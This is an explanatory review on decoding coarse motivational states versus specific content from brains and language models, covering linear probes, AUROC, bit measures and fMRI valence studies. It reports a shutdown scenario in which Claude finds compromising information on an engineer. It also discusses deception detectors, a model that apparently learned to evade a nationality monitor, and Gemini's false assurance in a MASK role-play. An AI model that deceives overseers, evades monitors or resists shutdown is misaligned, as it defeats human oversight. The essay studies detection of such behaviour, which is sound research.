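# Decoding coarse motivational states and specific content from brains and AI models

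## What it means to decode a state from a brain or an AI model

In neuroscience and AI research, decoding means using recordings of a network's internal activity to infer what the network represents. The network may be a brain or an artificial neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A decoder is the procedure that turns the recording into a guess. Neuroscientists use decoders to study perception and emotion, and to let paralysed people control a cursor or a robotic arm. AI researchers use them mostly when a model's output alone is not enough to tell what the model is doing.

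Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a case from the company's safety tests of its language model Claude. In a simulated office, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and comes across compromising information about him. In some runs, Claude does not use the information and writes nothing to suggest that it has recognised a test. For one such run, a verbalizer (a language model trained to describe another model's activity in ordinary text) still produced this line: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

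An overseer who has only the innocent-looking reply might ask whether the model is trying to deceive anyone. That question is about a coarse state, a property with few possible values that affects much of what a system does. The overseer might instead ask exactly what the model represents, such as that the emails are fake or that a refusal will look good to whoever reads the transcript. The answer is then specific content, one particular fact or plan out of very many. In information theory, this difference is measured in bits, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Whether the coarse question is also easier to answer depends on how researchers build and score decoders, and on what counts as "trying to deceive".

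### From recording to guess

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes a very simple brain experiment. On each of many trials, a volunteer in a scanner looks at one of two striped patterns with different tilts. The researchers record the brain activity on each trial and label it with the pattern shown. They pick a region, here part of the primary visual cortex, and represent the activity in each voxel (a small cube of tissue in the scan) as one number. With N voxels, each trial becomes a point in an N-dimensional space, and a classifier learns the boundary that best separates the points with different labels. The researchers then test the classifier on trials left out of its training and count how often it gives the right label. They repeat the training and testing with a different share of the trials held out each time and average the results.

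A decoder must be tested on data held out from its training. As Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016) point out in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, a program that merely stored every training image with its label would make no errors on those images but would be useless on any other. They advise holding out 10 to 20 percent of the data at a time, over many random splits. Brain signals recorded close together in time resemble each other, so a test scan taken just after a training scan partly duplicates it. Holding out whole sessions or whole people is safer.

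AI researchers use the same method, with prompts in place of striped patterns. Labeling is harder for them because they have no record of what a model intended that is comparable to the record of which pattern was on the screen.

### What the recordings contain

Brain decoders work from four main kinds of recording, each of which captures only part of the brain's activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the ratio of oxygenated to deoxygenated blood, which shifts with neural activity. It covers the whole brain with a precision of a few millimetres (Williams and Henson, 2018, *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*), but the blood response peaks three to six seconds after the neural activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp that arise when tens of thousands of neurons are active together. Its timing is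 precise, but the tissue between the brain and the electrodes blurs the signal, and its source in the brain is hard to locate. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the currents that produce these voltages, with equally precise timing and less blurring. It can locate a source to within a few centimetres, though rarely with certainty.

Implanted electrodes give much finer detail. Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026) report in *Brain-computer interface* that an electrode on the brain's surface, or a depth electrode, picks up activity from roughly 500,000 surrounding neurons, while microelectrodes inside the cortex can register a single neuron firing. Implanted electrodes cover less of the brain, however, because safety limits their number and, according to *A Gaussian Process Model of Human Electrocorticographic Data*, patients' clinical needs determine where they go.

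This measurement problem doesn't arise with a language model, because researchers who can run the model can copy all its internal values exactly, as often as they like. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers for every token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Researchers still have to choose which activations to study. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly at one layer about two-thirds of the way through. For some experiments, the researchers averaged the activations from a story's fiftieth token to its end. For others, they used the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins.

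### Linear probes

The usual decoder for activations is a probe, a small classifier that reads one labelled property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name for work on image-recognition networks. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products together and adds a constant, the bias:

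score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

If the score passes a threshold, the probe outputs "yes". Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the activation is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and the bias is −0.5. The score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, which is above a threshold of zero, so the probe outputs "yes", meaning "deceptive". Training finds the weights and bias that classify the labelled examples correctly. With more than two possible answers, the probe computes a score for each and converts the scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they take a reading without altering the model.

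Researchers keep the classifier this simple because a network may contain information in a form that nothing downstream can easily use. Alain and Bengio compare this to a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains the whole image but which nobody could read in time to run away. A linear probe succeeds only if the network already represents the property in a convenient form, whereas a more powerful classifier might convert the information itself or simply memorise the training data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes Hewitt and Liang's check for memorising, which is to retrain the probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe still scores well, its success comes from its own ability to memorise rather than from the network.

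Even an excellent probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, as Belinkov stresses. Ritchie and colleagues make the same argument about brains. They reject the inference from "we can decode it" to "the brain represents it", which they call the decoder's dictum. Their best example is the striped-pattern experiment, where decoding works although a typical voxel is coarser than the columns of cells that code for tilt, and nobody is sure what signal the decoder uses. Researchers can also steer a language model by adding the probe's direction to its activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected. Such a change is evidence that the model uses the information, whereas the probe's accuracy is not.

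### Accuracy, chance level and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of a decoder's answers that are right, and it means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. Chance is 50 percent with two equally common answers, 20 percent with five, and 6.7 percent with the fifteen emotions in one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests. An accuracy of 45 percent is worse than chance in the first case but nearly seven times chance in the last. Raw accuracies therefore cannot be compared directly between a two-way decoder of a coarse state and a thousand-way decoder of words.

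Those chance levels also assume unlimited data. With 200 trials and two possible answers, a decoder must exceed 56 percent accuracy to beat guessing at the usual 5 percent significance level, according to *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*. Smaller samples can produce even higher accuracy by chance. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70 percent accuracy on two-way problems with meaningless labels.

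Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is rare. If 10 of 1,000 replies are deceptive, a detector that outputs "honest" every time is 99 percent accurate. Papers on deception therefore tend to report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three deceptive replies get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest ones get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive reply has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Accuracy on the same seven replies depends on the threshold, with five correct at 0.5 and six at 0.35. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it also doesn't show how many false alarms an overseer would get at the threshold used in practice.

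### Four things that "motivational state" can mean

A motivational state is what a system is drawn towards, averse to or aiming at. Researchers who claim to decode one may mean any of four properties. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and psychologists usually pair it with arousal, the emotion's intensity. Emotion category is which emotion it is; fear and sadness, for example, are both unpleasant but differ in other ways. Intent is the aim behind an action, which may differ from what the words or the action suggest. The topic of a request, harmful or harmless, is a property of the text and not a motivation, but it is easy to mistake for intent because harmful requests and bad aims often occur together.

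Suppose a user excitedly writes that he has his neighbour's banking password and asks how to move the money without a trace. The model replies in a friendly tone with instructions it has deliberately garbled so that the theft will fail. From the user's message, a valence decoder should output "pleasant" and a topic probe should output "harmful". An emotion decoder should output "excitement", which valence alone could not distinguish from contentment. None of these outputs reveals that the model intends to mislead the user, and all three would be the same if it had openly refused. Deception can also occur on a harmless topic and in a pleasant tone, as when a sales assistant hides from a customer that a warranty has run out.

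In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes the concepts active in a system from its attitudes, such as belief, desire and intention. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Likewise, a system that believes a war has broken out differs greatly from one that has a war as its goal. A topic probe only needs to detect concepts, but an intent decoder has to recover an attitude. "Coarse" is therefore a slightly misleading word for intent decoding, because the answer is one of two but the state that makes it true may be intricate. For specific content, the extreme case is what Chalmers calls "thought logging", a record of all the relevant attitudes in a system over time. A decoder that reads activations would capture only the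 attitudes active at the moment, because dormant ones are stored in the model's weights.

Intent is also the hardest of the four to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest error and reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead or a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. It also excludes actors and novelists, who knowingly say false things to an audience that knows they are fiction. But strategic deception and the behaviours this definition excludes can look the same from outside. One model that Smith and colleagues discuss learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities and a penalty for mentioning nationality. It began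 describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This could be a plan to get past the monitor, or a habit that training reinforced with no plan behind it. To tell which, researchers would have to vary what the model has been told and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

### Being in a state and representing one

Someone watching a film can see that a character is grieving without feeling grief themselves. The viewer's brain then represents grief, but the viewer is not in that state. A decoder trained on scans of people watching sad films may therefore have learned to detect either perceived grief or felt grief. *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions* treats the two kinds of emotion as separate things to measure for this reason.

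The problem is worse with language models because much of what they process is other people's words. When an angry customer writes in, activations that represent anger may concern the customer, someone the customer mentions, or the tone of the coming reply. To separate these, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express, and compared the activations at the end of the user's message with those at the colon before the answer. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of a human with the emotion, and do not claim that the model feels anything. In this sense, a machine can workably be said to be in a state when that state shapes what the machine itself does next.

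The same distinction applies to intent. A model summarising a spy novel must represent the characters' deceit without intending to deceive anyone itself. Other cases are less clear. Smith and colleagues discuss one from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, in which the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents in a facility under the White House. Only the agent knows about a recent incident there, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, gave a false assurance and included stage directions describing its rigid posture. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. If they are right, a probe trained on such answers learns to detect when a model is playing a liar.

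### Three tests of generalization

How well a decoder carries over to data unlike its training data is its transfer, and researchers test it at three distances.

One test of a decoder uses new examples from the same source as the training data, such as more trials from the same session or more prompts from the same dataset. Nearly every published decoder passes some version of this test. It is the least informative test because any accidental difference that separated the two classes in training will also separate them in the test set.

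In a new situation, the circumstances differ but the property being decoded is the same. For a brain, this might be a session on another day or another kind of stimulus, and for a language model it is usually another dataset. *False Sense of Security* (2025), for example, tests probes trained to recognise harmful requests in one dataset on other datasets, both harmful and benign. It also compares the probes with a simple classifier based on short word sequences, to see whether they respond to harmfulness or to phrasing. For deception, the most important situation is a capable model actually trying to deceive its overseers, but Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of this that they can label with confidence.

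New individuals are other people or other models. Varoquaux and colleagues note that only predictions on new subjects support conclusions about a population, and that even these can mislead if, say, patients move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers do. Moving a decoder between language models faces a more basic obstacle, because two models may have activations of different lengths, and even where the lengths match, the seventh number in one does not correspond to the seventh number in the other. Researchers must either learn a mapping between the two models or train a new probe on the second, an approach that reuses the training method but not the original decoder.

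## Theoretical reasons why a coarse state might be easier to decode

Reported accuracy is usually higher for decoders of coarse states than for decoders of specific content, partly because coarse decoders have fewer wrong answers to choose from. Engineers who build brain-computer interfaces for people too paralysed to speak faced this problem early, since some of their devices choose between two options and others choose one symbol from a grid of 36. Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, reviewed 72 articles on such devices and found twelve combinations of performance measures, with 38 of the articles reporting only accuracy.

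### Accuracy and bits

Thompson and colleagues recommend measuring information instead. If a decoder chooses among N options and is right with probability P, the usual formula for the information in each decision, in bits, is:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

The first term is the uncertainty before the decoder answers. The other two terms, which are never positive, together subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards about whether the answer is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other N − 1 options is correct. A decoder at chance scores 0 bits and a perfect one scores log₂ N.

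A decoder that labels a state pleasant or unpleasant and is right 90 percent of the time gains 1.000 − 0.137 − 0.332 = 0.531 bits of information. A decoder that picks one word out of fifty and is right only half the time gains 5.644 − 0.500 − 3.307 = 1.837 bits, more than three times as much. Yet the valence decoder recovers 53 percent of the one bit available, while the word decoder recovers only 33 percent of its 5.6 bits. Which task is easier therefore depends on whether one counts the information gained or the uncertainty left over. An overseer with one yes-or-no question will mostly care about the uncertainty left over.

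The formula assumes that the options are equally common, that the decoder is equally good at all of them and that its errors spread evenly over the wrong answers. Real decoders break these assumptions, which can make the formula's estimate too low or too high. Suppose the fifty words form 25 pairs of near-synonyms, and the decoder always finds the right pair but can't tell its two members apart. It is right half the time, so the formula gives 1.84 bits, but the decoder leaves only one bit of uncertainty and so delivers 4.64 bits. For the detector that is 99 percent accurate because it always outputs "honest", the formula gives 0.92 bits. The true figure is zero, because an output that never changes carries no information.

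Researchers can avoid both errors by counting how often each true answer leads to each output and computing the mutual information from that table. This is difficult when the table is large. A 36-symbol speller needs 1,296 entries, while the speller studies that Thompson and colleagues surveyed measured performance on an average of about 30 selections. A two-way decoder needs only four entries, so researchers who decode coarse states have little excuse for omitting the table.

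### Adding up the finer options

Measuring information in bits corrects for the number of options, but two experiments may also differ in their recordings, volunteers and amount of data. Decoding both the coarse label and the specific content from the same recording gives a cleaner comparison. A short proof then shows that the coarse label is at least as easy to decode, provided that it is a function of the content, meaning that the exact content determines the label. For example, anyone who knows that a picture shows a hammer also knows that it shows a tool.

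An ideal decoder computes the true probability of each possible content given the recording. To decode the specific content, it picks the most likely one, which has some probability p. To decode the coarse state, it adds up the probabilities of all the contents that share a label and picks the label with the largest total. The label of the most likely content has a total of at least p, because p is part of that sum, so the chosen label's total is also at least p. The coarse guess is therefore at least as likely to be right as the specific guess for every recording, and so also on average.

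Suppose that after one recording the probabilities are 0.30 for "funeral", 0.25 for "wedding", 0.25 for "party" and 0.20 for "picnic". The best guess at the word is "funeral", which has a 30 percent chance of being right. The best guess at the valence is "pleasant", which has a 70 percent chance of being right even though the most likely word is unpleasant.

This guarantee applies only to raw accuracy, which doesn't account for chance level. Suppose a recording shows only whether a word is short or long, and a list of forty words contains ten pleasant and ten unpleasant words of each length. The decoder can then guess the word with 5 percent accuracy, which is twice the chance level and a gain of one bit. Its accuracy for valence is ten times as high, but that 50 percent is exactly chance, so the recording provides no information about valence. Measured in bits, the guarantee is reversed,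 because a recording can never carry more information about a label computed from the content than about the content itself. If a laboratory decodes valence at 70 percent and words at 30 percent from the same scans, the smaller number of valence categories could by itself explain the difference. Evidence that the brain represents valence more clearly would have to come from scores that account for chance.

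Coarse decoders have a practical advantage that the proof leaves out. A real decoder has to estimate the true probabilities from labelled examples, and a thousand trials provide 500 examples of each valence but only 20 of each word in a list of fifty. If the coarse advantage comes from having more examples per category, it should shrink as datasets grow.

### Where the guarantee fails

A linear probe can fall well short of the ideal decoder. Suppose a language model's activations contain two numbers about a statement. The first is 1 if the model represents the statement as true and 0 if it represents it as false. The second is 1 if the model's output asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The output is a knowing falsehood when the two numbers differ, so a probe for knowing falsehoods must score (1, 0) and (0, 1) above its threshold and (0, 0) and (1, 1) below it. With weights w₁ and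 w₂ and bias b, the scores of the two false cases add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The scores of the two truthful cases have the same sum, so the false cases cannot both be above the threshold while the truthful ones are both below it. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four cases correctly.

This is the smallest example of parity, the question of whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. One linear probe can recover the belief and another can recover the assertion, but no linear probe can recover the coarse label, which is whether the two mismatch. A more flexible decoder could recover it. A linear probe could too if the model itself computes the mismatch and stores it as a third number, but whether models do this is an empirical question. If they don't, linear probes for lying should do badly even where probes for belief do well.

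The proof also requires the coarse label to follow from the content, but intent often doesn't follow from any content an observer can see. Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that an expired warranty is still valid. This is an honest mistake if the assistant misread the date, but probably deception if it read the date correctly. The words are the same either way, so if the two cases are equally common, a decoder that recovers every word has perfect accuracy on the content but only 50 percent on the intent. Felt emotion doesn't always follow from visible content either, since a photograph of a dog may please one viewer and frighten another who was once bitten.

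The proof works again if "content" includes the assistant's beliefs and aims, because intent is then a function of content. But this broader content is close to the thought log that Chalmers describes, and nobody has a list of its possible values over which to sum probabilities. The proof then shows only that intent cannot be harder to decode than a complete record of beliefs and aims, and intent can still easily be harder to decode than the words or the topic.

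### Averaging over time

A mood may last for minutes, whereas a spoken word lasts a fraction of a second. If the state stays constant while the noise in the recording varies, a decoder can average many samples to cancel some of the noise.

The usual measure of how well a score separates two classes is d′ ("d-prime"), the gap between the two class averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. When the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Averaging n independent samples divides the standard deviation by √n without changing the gap, so d′ grows in proportion to √n. A single sample with a d′ of 0.5 gives an AUROC of only 0.64, but averaging sixteen such samples gives a d′ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92.

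Averaging more samples makes each decision slower. With the best threshold, one sample at a d′ of 0.5 yields about 0.028 bits, and sixteen averaged samples yield 0.37 bits, or 0.023 per sample. That rate matters to someone spelling out a sentence with a brain-computer interface, which is why Thompson and colleagues object to accuracy figures that ignore how long each decision took. An overseer who needs one reliable answer about a whole conversation can wait longer for it.

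Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Successive brain scans overlap because the blood response is slow, and successive tokens in a language model share much of their context. If every pair of the sixteen samples has a correlation of 0.2, averaging them helps only as much as averaging four independent samples. The d′ is then 1 and the AUROC 0.76, and averaging more equally correlated samples would not raise d′ above about 1.12.

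The state must also persist for averaging to help. If a lie occupies only four tokens of a sixteen-token answer, averaging all sixteen cuts both the gap and the noise to a quarter, so d′ is still 0.5, no better than for one well-chosen token. If the same four-token lie were in a longer answer, the average would be worse than that single token. Emotion may not persist in a language model either, since Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

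Averaging can also help decode specific content, as long as the user holds it in mind. The user of a brain-controlled speller keeps attending to one letter while the device repeatedly flashes the rows and columns of the grid, and researchers routinely plot accuracy against the number of presentations. If persistence explains why coarse states are easier to decode, their advantage should grow with the length of the recording and disappear when both decoders use data from a single moment, or when the content lasts as long as the coarse state.

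### Shortcuts

However, training with coarse labels also gives a decoder more ways to succeed for the wrong reason, a problem machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning. The decoder can separate two classes using any single feature that differs between them, whether or not it reflects the motivational state. To identify one word out of fifty, it would have to learn more, because the same feature would only narrow down the options.

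Suppose a training set has 500 deceptive and 500 honest replies, and 95 percent of the deceptive ones but only 5 percent of the honest ones concern money. A probe that detects only the topic of money will be 95 percent accurate. If the model's activations also contain a real trace of intent that would give 80 percent accuracy, training will still put most of the weight on the topic, because it predicts the labels better. In a new dataset where half of each class concerns money, the topic probe's accuracy drops to 50 percent, while a probe for the real trace would have stayed at 80. Style can also be a confound, for instance if the researchers produced their deceptive examples by asking the model to play a role. In studies of emotion, the usual confound is arousal. If the unpleasant pictures show mutilated bodies and the pleasant ones show meadows, a decoder that detects only intensity will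 seem to decode valence, but it will misclassify a picture of a cheering crowd, which is both pleasant and intense.

To expose a shortcut, researchers have to break its correlation with the state they want to decode. For example, they can use deceptive replies about dull subjects and honest replies about criminal ones, or pleasant and unpleasant pictures matched for arousal. They can also check whether the probe beats a classifier that sees only the wording, as *False Sense of Security* did. Held-out examples from the same dataset don't expose a shortcut, because they contain the same correlation. Retraining on random labels doesn't either, because a probe that detects topic has still learned something real about the network.

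Averaging over a text can make the problem worse by strengthening the shortcut and diluting the signal, because a topic usually lasts for the whole text while an intention to mislead may affect only a few tokens. A coarse decoder that relies on a shortcut should score very well on data like its training data, then fall to around chance when the topic, style or arousal no longer matches the label. Specific-content decoders can also use shortcuts, such as word length, but it is harder to score well on fifty options that way.

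### Learning and steering in the brain

The arguments so far do not depend on how brains are built. One can also argue from Steven Byrnes's theory of brain architecture that coarse states should be easier to decode, at least when a decoder trained on one person is used on another. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains the theory plainly. Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, chiefly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and a steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem builds a model of the world during an animal's lifetime and can do little that is useful at birth. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired. It runs innate reflexes and sends the signals, such as reward, pain and hunger, that determine what the learning subsystem learns to pursue.

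In this scheme, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a learned concept such as "colleague", and those neurons may differ from person to person. It does specify the circuits for thirst and pain, so these should be in the same place and use the same types of cell in everyone. A decoder trained on some people ought to transfer to others more easily if it reads these innate signals than if it reads learned concepts.

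The anatomy suggests that the steering subsystem, though uniform, is not simple and has more than a few signals. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent cell atlases of the mouse brain and finds the greatest variety of neuron types in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons but repeats largely the same types. The paper compares the steering regions to the code in tax software, where programmers must write out each odd rule separately. Swallowing alone requires a circuit that times dozens of muscles and checks the breathing. According to Asterisk, Byrnes expects perhaps hundreds to thousands of distinct signals.

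Valence could still be simple. In Byrnes's theory, learned circuits called Thought Assessors predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, and one of them predicts how rewarding a thought is overall. Chen and Macosko likewise describe the steering subsystem as an arbiter that turns many competing needs into a common currency of pleasure, pain and drive. A decoder might read such a currency with a few numbers. The finer states look more scattered. Stimulating particular groups of cells produces thirst, itch or nausea in rodents, and stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has set off despair, shame and extreme generosity in patients.

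Those experiments show that deep structures can cause such states, which is stronger evidence than decoding would be, but they don't show that a scanner could detect the states. Many of the cell types in the steering regions are very rare, and a population of a few thousand neurons is much smaller than a voxel of a few millimetres. Scalp electrodes are even less able to pick up their activity. Most decoders use signals from the cortex, where innate signals mix with what each person has learned to connect to them, and two people may feel the same shame about different things. The steering signals also vary somewhat, since puberty, body fat and social rank all shift the balance between drives. The theory therefore predicts good transfer between people for decoders that reach the deep structures, and worse transfer for the decoders that most laboratories can build.

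It is uncertain how far the theory can be relied on. The Asterisk essay, though sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Chen and Macosko took the idea of the two subsystems from Byrnes and thank him for help with the writing, so their interpretation of the atlases does not independently confirm the theory, although the cell counts do.

These arguments give little reason to expect intent to be easier to decode. An intention to deceive involves a belief about what someone else believes and a plan to change it, both of which are learned. The innate part may be an accompanying emotion, such as fear of being caught. A decoder of that fear would run into the shortcut problem again, because it would flag nervous people who are telling the truth and miss calm liars.

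### Whether language models have a steering part

Language models have no hypothalamus, and their standard design includes no equivalent. Chen and Macosko compare them to the learning subsystem alone because they improve mainly through more parameters, data and training. Developers add the steering later, typically by training a separate reward model on human preferences and using its scores to adjust the finished network's weights. The reward model does not become part of the language model. *Brain-inspired LLM alignment*, a proposal for giving language models a more brain-like design, describes the agency of a standard model as "smeared through" its weights. If that is right, there is no separate part for a decoder to target.

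Byrnes gives a reason to expect this in *Foom & Doom 2*. He argues that a brain's behaviour ultimately comes from its reward signals, while a language model's comes mostly from imitating human text, and human-like desires and habits "come along for the ride". To illustrate, he guesses that a model's chance of writing a hard proof correctly is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 percent after it has learned to predict text, and 30 percent after all the later reinforcement learning. On those numbers, text prediction supplies about 156 bits of the improvement and reinforcement learning about 8. He adds that the balance could shift if developers scale up reinforcement learning enough, so the argument is weaker for models trained with a great deal of it.

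A model that imitates people may still represent valence compactly, because an author's mood helps predict the author's next words. But it would have learned valence the same way it learned everything else, so how it stores valence would depend on its training as much as how it stores the names of cities does. Two models trained on similar text might store information in similar ways, but that would help decoders of specific content transfer too. The architectural argument therefore predicts that decoders of affect will transfer better than decoders of specific content between people, but not between models.

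The AI component most like a steering part is a critic, which predicts how much reward a situation will bring. *Steering subsystems: capabilities, agency, and alignment* points out that most high-performing reinforcement learning systems use one. If a developer keeps the critic running, an overseer can read its estimate directly, without a decoder. The estimate would be far less than Byrnes wants, since he said in a 2022 interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, that he would love to know in full detail what an advanced AI is thinking, but was pessimistic about getting it. The estimate would also be a poor guide to intent, because a critic may value a lie that it predicts will succeed as highly as an honest answer.

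## Decoding valence, arousal and emotion category from the brain

Brain scans support part of the theoretical case for coarse states. A decoder trained on some people's scans can recover valence and arousal from another person's scans, but its accuracy is only slightly above chance for a single picture or film clip. The scores above 90 percent in this literature come from scans averaged over several trials, or from experiments that compare unpleasant material with neutral rather than pleasant material.

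### Single film clips and pictures

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses*, showed eleven volunteers 32 five-second film clips, such as children running around a playground, while an fMRI scanner recorded their brain activity. The clips had sound but no speech. There were eight clips for each combination of pleasant or unpleasant and intense or calm, so a clip's arousal gave no clue to its valence. Each volunteer saw every clip four times. The researchers trained a linear classifier on three of the four showings and tested it on the fourth. On average it got valence right on 66 percent of trials and arousal on 60 percent, where chance is 50. Individual scores for valence ranged from 59 to 80 percent.

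They then tested each of the eleven volunteers with decoders trained on the other ten. Accuracy was 61 percent for both valence and arousal. These cross-person decoders used the whole brain, while the within-person ones used only regions that respond to natural film with sound. When the cross-person decoders were also restricted to such regions, accuracy was 60 percent for valence and 58 percent for arousal. Decoding a new person's brain therefore lowered accuracy by about six points for valence and two for arousal. On a two-way choice, 66 percent accuracy corresponds to about 0.075 bits per clip, and 61 percent to about 0.035 bits.

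Decoding accuracy was slightly lower for still pictures in *Distributed Neural Processing Predictors of Multi-dimensional Properties of Affect* by Bush, Inman and colleagues (2017). Thirty-two adults each saw 45 pictures once. Decoders trained on 31 adults and tested on the remaining one reached 59 percent for valence and 56 percent for arousal. The task was harder than Kim's because a third of the pictures were meant to be neutral. The researchers split a nine-point rating scale at its midpoint, so a neutral picture rated 4.9 counted as unpleasant and one rated 5.1 as pleasant.

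In both cross-person tests, the people in the training set had seen the same clips or pictures as the person in the test set. A decoder could therefore do well by recognising brain activity typical of the playground clip, which was labelled pleasant in training, without detecting pleasure. Kim and colleagues checked for this within individuals by training on 31 clips and testing on the one left out. Accuracy was 74 percent for valence and 66 percent for arousal, so recognition of particular clips cannot explain their within-person results. They did not report a test that held out both the clip and the person.

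### Pleasant against unpleasant, or emotional against neutral

Near-infrared spectroscopy uses light to measure changes in blood oxygen at the surface of the cortex. *Predicting affective valence using cortical hemodynamic signals* (Trambaiolli, Biazoli and colleagues, 2018) used this method and reported much higher scores than the fMRI studies. The 49 participants looked at emotional and neutral pictures in one condition and imagined emotional and neutral experiences of their own in another. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each person and tested it on trials left out of training.

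| Comparison (chance is 50%) | Viewing pictures | Imagining |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant against neutral | 85% | 90% |
| Unpleasant against neutral | 82% | 92% |
| Pleasant against unpleasant | 58% | 45% |

Only the last row isolates valence, and it shows almost no effect. Trambaiolli and colleagues interpret the results as support for the view that one brain network handles both pleasant and unpleasant experience. A simpler possibility is that the decoders detected arousal. Participants rated the intensity of their experience at about 6 for pleasant pictures, 7 for unpleasant ones and only 3 for neutral ones, and the gap was wider when they imagined the scenes. The near-infrared sensors also measure only the cortical surface, so the brain may well separate pleasant from unpleasant experience in deeper regions.

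The decoders also failed to transfer between conditions. When trained on viewing and tested on imagining, or the reverse, they scored between 50 and 57 percent, and none reliably beat chance. The two conditions used the same people and equipment and differed only in the source of the emotion.

Researchers can avoid confusing arousal with valence by matching arousal across the two classes, as Kim and colleagues did, or by removing its effect statistically. Bo, Cui and colleagues (2026) did both in *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions*. The amygdala is a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, long associated with fear. Twenty volunteers saw 60 pictures five times each, and the pleasant and unpleasant ones had similar arousal ratings (5.8 and 6.2 on a nine-point scale). A decoder trained on nineteen people's amygdala activity predicted how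 pleasant each picture was for the twentieth, with a correlation of 0.16. This is statistically well above chance but accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in the ratings.

The average activity of the core amygdala predicted valence as accurately as the detailed pattern across its voxels did. Almost 99 percent of those voxels were more active for unpleasant pictures than for pleasant ones. At this resolution, then, the core amygdala represents valence as a single level of activity that rises for unpleasant things. Its individual neurons may not all follow this pattern, because one voxel can contain many that respond more to unpleasant things and a smaller number that respond more to pleasant ones. When Bo and colleagues widened the region to include surrounding tissue, the share of voxels that were more active for pleasant pictures rose to 19 percent, and the detailed pattern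 became the better predictor.

### Visual features and other people's ratings

Emotional pictures also look different from dull ones. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes computer models fitted to predict the amygdala's response to images. The predicted response rose with pleasantness, but it also rose with the amount of fine detail in the image, which has nothing to do with feeling. (The direction for pleasantness is the opposite of what Bo and colleagues found in the core amygdala, a sign of how unsettled even the basic facts about this structure are.)

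Kim and colleagues measured the colour, brightness, motion and sound of every clip and subtracted their estimated effects from the brain signal. This mattered most for arousal, because the intense clips contained more motion. Their main analysis also excluded regions that responded to a flickering checkerboard or a plain beep. These controls address simple features but not subject matter. Unpleasant picture sets are full of wounds, weapons and snarling animals, so a decoder that recognises injured bodies would appear to decode distress.

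The labels cause a different problem, because many experiments use normative ratings, the average scores that other people gave the same pictures. A volunteer who likes spiders is then counted as having an unpleasant experience whenever a spider appears. Bush and colleagues could test how much this mattered, because their participants also rated each picture as negative, neutral or positive. Decoding was 61 percent accurate with these personal ratings and 59 percent with normative ones, which was not a significant difference. *Common Functional Brain States Encode both Perceived Emotion and the Psychophysiological Response* (2018) reports a later experiment with nineteen people. In it, Bush, Privratsky and colleagues nevertheless blame normative ratings for most of the variation that their decoders failed to explain.

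### Signatures meant to work on anyone

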